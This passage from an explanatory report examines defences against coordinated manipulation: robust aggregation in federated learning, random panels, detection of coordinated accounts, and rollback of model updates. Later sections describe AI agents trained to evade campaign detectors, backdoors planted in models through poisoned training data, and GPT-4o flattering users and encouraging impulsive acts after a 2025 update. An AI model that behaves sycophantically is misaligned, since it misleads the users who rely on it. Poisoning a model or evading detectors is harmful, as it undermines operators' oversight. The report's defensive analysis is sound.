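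If everyone has the same underlying preferences, Mehestan is certain to recover them once the number of voters on each item exceeds

(8/L) × (largest difference between items / smallest difference)².

If L is 0.1 and the largest difference is four times the smallest, the formula gives 1,280 voters per item. Halving L doubles that number. This many voters is enough in the worst case, and many situations should need fewer. In a simulation with 150 voters and no attack, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly.

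A limit per voter protects a score only as well as identity checks stop one person from voting through many accounts. With L at 0.1, moving a score by one point takes at least ten accounts, which cost about a dollar at ten cents each. Reducing L to 0.001 raises the minimum to 1,000 accounts and $100, but then honest voters also need at least 1,000 people, all in agreement, to move a score by one point. The method works best where there are many honest voters or fake accounts are expensive.

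### Random panels

An operator can also prevent a group from choosing where to vote by selecting voters at random. Suppose a town of 100,000 people holds an open online poll, and only 2,000 members of a bloc and 1,000 other residents vote. The bloc casts two thirds of the votes. If the town instead draws a panel of 100 residents at random and everyone drawn accepts, the bloc can expect two seats, and its chance of getting ten or more is about 1 in 29,000.

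This protection depends heavily on who accepts the invitation. If every bloc member accepts and the town replaces people who decline with further random draws, the bloc's expected number of seats rises quickly.

| Share of other residents who accept | Bloc's expected seats out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 20% | 9 |
| 5% | 29 |
| 2% | 51 |

At an acceptance rate of 2%, a bloc that makes up one in 50 residents can expect a narrow majority. The open poll is a more extreme case, since only about 1% of the other residents took part. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training. A robust rule's protection in each round depends on the attackers' share of that round's participants, not their share of the whole population.

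To raise the response rate, the town can pay panel members, offer childcare and keep contacting people who don't reply. Leaving seats empty when people decline wouldn't help, because the bloc would still hold the same share of the filled seats. The town also needs a reliable list of residents to draw from, since fake names on the list would increase the bloc's share. Low response also limits X's population sample filtering in Community Notes.

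Frequent draws create another risk. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that when a server trains with a new random set of participants each round, it will sometimes draw a majority of attackers, even if they are a minority overall. If 30% of participants are attackers and the server draws ten at a time, attackers have a majority in about 5% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, this is almost certain to happen at least once. Drawing more participants each round reduces the risk, as does limiting how much any one round can change the system.

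A panel also discards nearly all the honest information available. If the town's residents favour a plan by 52% to 48%, a random panel of 100 will have a majority against it about 31% of the time. A sincere group that makes up 2% of the town would get two seats on average, the same as the bloc, but has a 13% chance of getting none. For a group of 0.5%, that chance is 61%. Such groups get their fair share of seats over many panels, but this doesn't help them much if the decision that matters to them is made only once.

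### When a sincere minority looks like an attack

Suppose 90 of 100 participants send a server the number 0 and ten send 1. The ten may be attackers, in which case the honest participants' average is 0, or they may be a sincere minority with ten attackers hidden among the other 90, in which case it is about 0.11. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. A rule that accepts any 90 participants who agree will return 0 and exclude the minority. This example produces the minimum error of f/(n − 2f) from the theory of robust training, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of participants.

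Preparing for more attackers than exist makes the problem worse. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that if a server prepares for g attackers among n participants and only f exist, the minimum rises to g/(n − f − g). If a server prepares for 20 attackers among 100 participants, the minimum is 0.25 even if everyone is honest.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 honest participants who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Averaging the updates gave 98.8% accuracy, but Krum gave 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Krum and the median treated the rarer digits as noise, so the models learned only the most common ones.

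In another test, five of 25 participants attacked by copying one honest participant. Nobody can filter out such attackers by inspecting their updates. Here the defences did far more harm than the attack alone. Accuracy fell to 64% under the median and 37% under Krum, while plain averaging still reached 93%.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing as a remedy. The server puts participants into small random groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies the robust rule to those averages. Rare data then become part of many averages that look ordinary. But one attacker can spoil a whole group. If ten of 100 participants are attackers and the server pairs everyone up, as many as ten of the 50 pairs could be corrupted, which would double the attackers' share from 10% to 20%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky random grouping may leave the groups as different from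 one another as the individuals were.

No algorithm can remove the conflict entirely. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that varied data lower the breakdown point of every training method from one half to

1 / (2 + B²),

where B measures how much faster honest participants' updates diverge as the average update gets larger. If B is 1, the breakdown point is a third, and if B is 2, it is a sixth.

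Limiting how much any group can change a model harms honest participants who are unusual, and these are often people the model already serves badly. Sun and colleagues examined a filter that rejects the largest updates. It removed 61% to 69% of the attackers' updates, but also 22% to 36% of those from the worst-served fifth of honest participants. Under one attack on the digit-recognition task, it rejected 92% of that group's updates. Their own filter was much more accurate, but when it was set up for four attackers and there were none, it rejected honest participants instead.

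Participants with unusual updates can be small or large. In Malkani's heart disease data, the most unusual updates came from a Swiss hospital with 30 patients, and the median gave it about half the influence of an average hospital. In the skin images, they came from the largest centre, which also got about half. Weighting the median by size protects large hospitals but can leave small ones with no influence, as happened to the Swiss hospital. Average accuracy with the weighted median was only half a point lower than with a weighted average (73.8% against 74.3%), but accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 63.0% to 58.8%.

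Minorities seem to fare better under rules that cap each participant's influence than under rules for choosing whom to trust. One such cap, centred clipping, shortens any update that lies too far from a reference point but rejects none. In Malkani's tests without attackers, the unweighted version came within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two datasets and beat it by 2.5 points on the third. It also kept its accuracy in the test with rare digits. However, attackers keep some influence too. In a test on breast cancer data with the largest region as the attacker, the attack did 8.7 points of damage under clipping and 3.6 under the median.

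An operator who tracks only average accuracy may not notice which participants are harmed. In one of Malkani's tests on the heart data, an attacker kept its updates within the normal range of honest ones. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points of accuracy when updates were combined by taking the median, but almost nothing when they were simply averaged. Malkani therefore recommends tracking each hospital's results separately. A platform could do the same for groups of users, although it would first need to know which groups to look for.

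## Detecting coordination and undoing the damage

Rules that limit each participant's influence still leave a large group some power, and stricter limits also silence honest minorities. Operators therefore need to detect groups that are already coordinating and reverse what they have done.

### Linking accounts

Each account in a campaign can look ordinary, so researchers compare accounts with one another. They look for pairs that repost the same material, use the same hashtags and links, write in similar words or post at the same times. They then connect each suspiciously similar pair in a network, where a campaign tends to appear as a dense cluster. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) reports that detection improved significantly when the comparison included the apps that accounts used to post.

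Some similarity arises by chance. Suppose two independent accounts each share 20 links from a pool of 10,000 equally popular ones. On average, they have 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 links in common. The table shows how this average changes if the accounts are more active or choose from fewer links.

| Two independent accounts | Average links in common | Chance of three or more in common |
|---|---|---|
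| Each shares 20 of 10,000 links | 0.04 | 1 in 131,000 |
| Each shares 200 of 10,000 links | 4 | 77% |
| Each shares 20 of the same 100 popular links | 4 | 82% |

Three shared links would be strong evidence of coordination between two quiet accounts chosen in advance. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and about 380 of those would share at least three links by chance. If the analyst requires five shared links, the expected number of innocent pairs flagged falls to about 0.014.

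Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) build these corrections into their method in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. They give more weight to items that few accounts use, then estimate how similar two accounts would be if the same items were assigned at random, given each account's activity and each item's popularity. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

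The researchers tested the method on nine state-backed campaigns. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75. Its scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. These scores leave out accounts with too little activity to compare, including about half of the campaign accounts in the data.

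*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes a network of this kind. The researchers compared 49,333 accounts by whom they reposted and by their hashtags, links, words and images, and kept only the strongest 0.001% of connections. This left 542 accounts in 11 clusters, which the researchers examined by hand.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a different method. It first checks whether a product's ratings in some period depart from their usual pattern by more than chance would explain, and only then looks at which accounts took part. An account that repeatedly takes part when ratings are distorted builds up a high score, while an equally active honest account's positive and negative scores tend to cancel out.

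In a test with fake ratings planted in old Amazon data, the method's AUC was 0.744 even though fake and honest accounts were equally active. But the test compared each attacked product with a clean copy of the same data, which a real operator wouldn't have. The method also can't identify attackers who use each account only once, though buying a new account for every rating makes a campaign more expensive.

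### Estimating what a group changed

Finding a group doesn't reveal how much it achieved. An operator can recount a vote without the group's ballots, but nobody knows what people on a social network would have shared anyway. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a group's reach with the greatest reach it could have had.

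One way to measure how well a coordinated group spreads a post is to count the ordinary accounts that reposted it directly from a member of the group. This count is then compared with how many ordinary accounts the same number of members could have reached from the best positions in the same chain of reposts. If the group passed a post to 20 ordinary accounts and could have passed it to 200, it achieved 10% of its potential. Among 4,116 chains from the 2019 UK general election, coordinated accounts often achieved only about 10% in the larger ones.

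Several state campaigns did much better. The researchers simulated how far a message would spread if a campaign's accounts started it and each connection had a 30% chance of passing it on. The accounts in most of the Iranian campaigns, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, spread the message about as far as, or farther than, the same number of accounts chosen for their central positions. Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally did worse.

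The British figure may be low partly because detection software picked out the coordinated accounts, perhaps wrongly, whereas the platform itself identified the state campaigns. Both methods estimate reach, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind or whether people would have reposted the same message from somebody else.

### Fans, protesters and attackers who adapt

People can behave alike without being part of a deceptive campaign. K-pop fans flooded hashtags with similar clips in 2020, and protesters and people following a news story can also look coordinated. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) concludes that its algorithms probably picked up a significant amount of this organic activity on TikTok, which encourages some kinds of similarity between users. A cluster of similar accounts is therefore a reason to investigate, and someone still has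 to judge whether the group deceived anyone or harmed the service.

Attackers can also avoid a test once they know what it looks for. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) used a language model to write fictional campaigns and inserted them into data from 195 real Telegram channels. A detector that looked for identical text found copied messages perfectly but did no better than chance once each channel paraphrased them. A detector that looked for simultaneous posting had an AUC of at least 0.95 when channels posted within five minutes of one another, but only 0.42 to 0.54 (0.5 is chance) when they spread their posts over six hours.

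Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It caught paraphrased campaigns, even ones that mixed English and Russian, as long as each channel posted the message four times a day. When channels with varied writing styles posted it only once a day, the detector had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels to catch 80% of the campaign.

The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. In another test, a detector based on wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Some of the groups are small, but the differences have a plausible explanation, since channels that relay the same news agencies resemble one another. An operator who removed channels automatically on this evidence would silence some political communities more than others.

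In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied adaptation using data from 20 state campaigns on Twitter. They trained AI agents to imitate campaign accounts while avoiding a detector, and the most evasive agents learned to wait longer between posts and repost less. The table gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed accounts and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5 here.

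| What the detector uses | Familiar campaigns | Unfamiliar state actors | Most evasive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each account's activity | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| The text of each account's posts | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Similarities between accounts | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Connections between accounts, and text | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Each account's history, after training against evasive agents | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

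Comparing accounts seems to make detection harder to evade, although the agents were trained only against detectors that examine one account at a time. The last row shows the researchers' own detector, which was trained against agents of the same kind. It still missed only 18% to 23% of new agents trained specifically to evade it.

Attackers can lose some of their audience when they evade detection. Agents that learned only to attract reactions became easier to catch, because they adopted the rapid, emotional reposting typical of earlier campaigns. But agents that had first learned to attract reactions kept much of that advantage when they learned to evade detection.

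Campaign accounts are usually rare, so even a good detector can flag mostly innocent people. Against adaptive agents in general, the researchers' detector missed 15% of campaign accounts and flagged 10% of ordinary ones. If 1% of a million accounts belonged to campaigns, a detector with these error rates would flag 8,500 accounts correctly and 99,000 wrongly. About 92% of the flagged accounts would be innocent, so a flag alone can't justify an automatic ban.

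### The dispute over openness

Attackers adapt to tests they know about, so operators have a reason to keep their methods secret. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding flaws. Twitter provided evidence for both points when it published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023.

Within two weeks of Twitter's code release, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had analysed a reported flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, a group could lower an account's reputation score by arranging for many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and attackers did so in March and April. Twitter replied that it had deliberately let such reactions affect ranking. The release helped outsiders document the weakness and may have taught more people to exploit it, but it probably doesn't explain the March attacks, since the code came out on the last day of that month.

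The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* accepts that published code can help people game a platform. It argues that this doesn't justify secrecy, because operators can detect gaming and make their algorithms more resistant, but notes that Twitter had dismissed many of its engineers.

So far, people seeking attention may have used X's published code more than auditors have. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) says that systematic audits of such code are rare, and that commentary on a 2025 update came mostly from informal posts that tried to reverse-engineer the algorithm or help readers reach a wider audience. X released code again in January 2026, but Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers found it little help in understanding how the platform works. A partial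 release can therefore give attackers hints while leaving out what auditors need.

Community Notes is a better argument for openness, because the ratings that X publishes alongside the code helped outsiders expose the five accounts in the British election. The published ratings also help attackers.

Theoretical work suggests that the effect of secrecy depends on what users want. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error caused by hiding a classifier from the people it classifies, and identifies conditions under which hiding it does increase error. People who don't know the rule still try to guess it, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that secrecy can multiply the limit on an operator's mistakes, in one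 case by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much people rely on older versions of the rule. If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times as high.

These results mostly concern people who want a good outcome for themselves, such as loan applicants. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that an operator that makes random choices does better to reveal those choices to such people, because it can then encourage honesty. Against an adversary who wants the system to fail, the operator does better to hide them. A group trying to hijack a platform is closer to that adversary. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and past data but not upcoming random choices, such as which raters the operator will ask next.

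### Making changes cheap to undo

A group has more trouble keeping control of a system if undoing a change takes less work than making it. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, and an editor can restore one with a few clicks. If a group wants to keep a false sentence on a page all day and other editors remove it after ten minutes each time, the group has to insert it 144 times. Each attempt gives administrators another reason to block the group's accounts or lock the page. If removal takes 20 minutes, the group needs only 72 insertions.

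*When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) studied four outages of ClueBot NG, a program that automatically reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia. The outages happened in the first half of 2011 and lasted days or weeks at a time. During them, the average time to revert an edit almost doubled. Other editors and tools reverted a smaller proportion of edits at first but eventually caught up, so the bot made corrections faster but wasn't essential to them.

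The study covers vandalism in general, and an organised group might have defended its edits. Easy reversal also helps whoever controls the system. On Croatian Wikipedia, the captured administration could undo its critics' edits and then block the critics.

Some actions can't simply be reverted. Beanstalk's voters had no way to reverse the payment to their attacker, and Steem's users could undo their defeat only by moving to Hive. An execution delay helps because people can still cancel a decision before it takes effect. Speed matters even when a repair is possible, since removing a false claim that misled voters on election day doesn't change the result if it happens the next morning.

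### Rolling back a model

A developer can undo a bad model update by restoring an earlier version it has kept. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, overly agreeable. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. Nobody had attacked the model, and the users who rated it did not need to coordinate.

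OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Such trials are meant to expose problems while few people are affected, but these users liked the new version. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, though none specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial missed the problem because it relied on users' approval, which had also contributed to the problem in training. A trial could miss deliberate poisoning for a similar reason if its ratings came from the same accounts as the training feedback.

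The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days could expose many of them to the flattery. But ChatGPT stayed available throughout, whereas Microsoft had to take Tay offline. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and block future releases over behaviour problems, even when users' ratings were good.

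OpenAI could act quickly because it knew which update had caused the problem. Poisoned data can stay hidden for much longer. Suppose a developer updates a model every week, a group plants a backdoor in week 10, and somebody finds it in week 30. Returning to the version from week 9 removes the backdoor, but also 21 weeks of other improvements. If the developer doesn't know when the poisoning began, it can't be sure which old version is clean. Deleting the poisoned documents from the training data isn't enough, because the model has already learned from them.

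A developer can repair a model more precisely with a record of where each document or rating came from, when it arrived and which versions of the model learned from it. Once someone identifies an attacker, the developer can go back to the last version before that attacker's first contribution, remove everything from the same source and retrain on the rest. This requires much less retraining if the poisoned data entered during a late stage, such as fine-tuning, than if it was in the original training text.

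Such records help little if nobody can tell which contributions are poisoned, and a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. A developer that can't find the poisoned documents may have to retrain the model using only sources it trusts and lose any useful data from the others.
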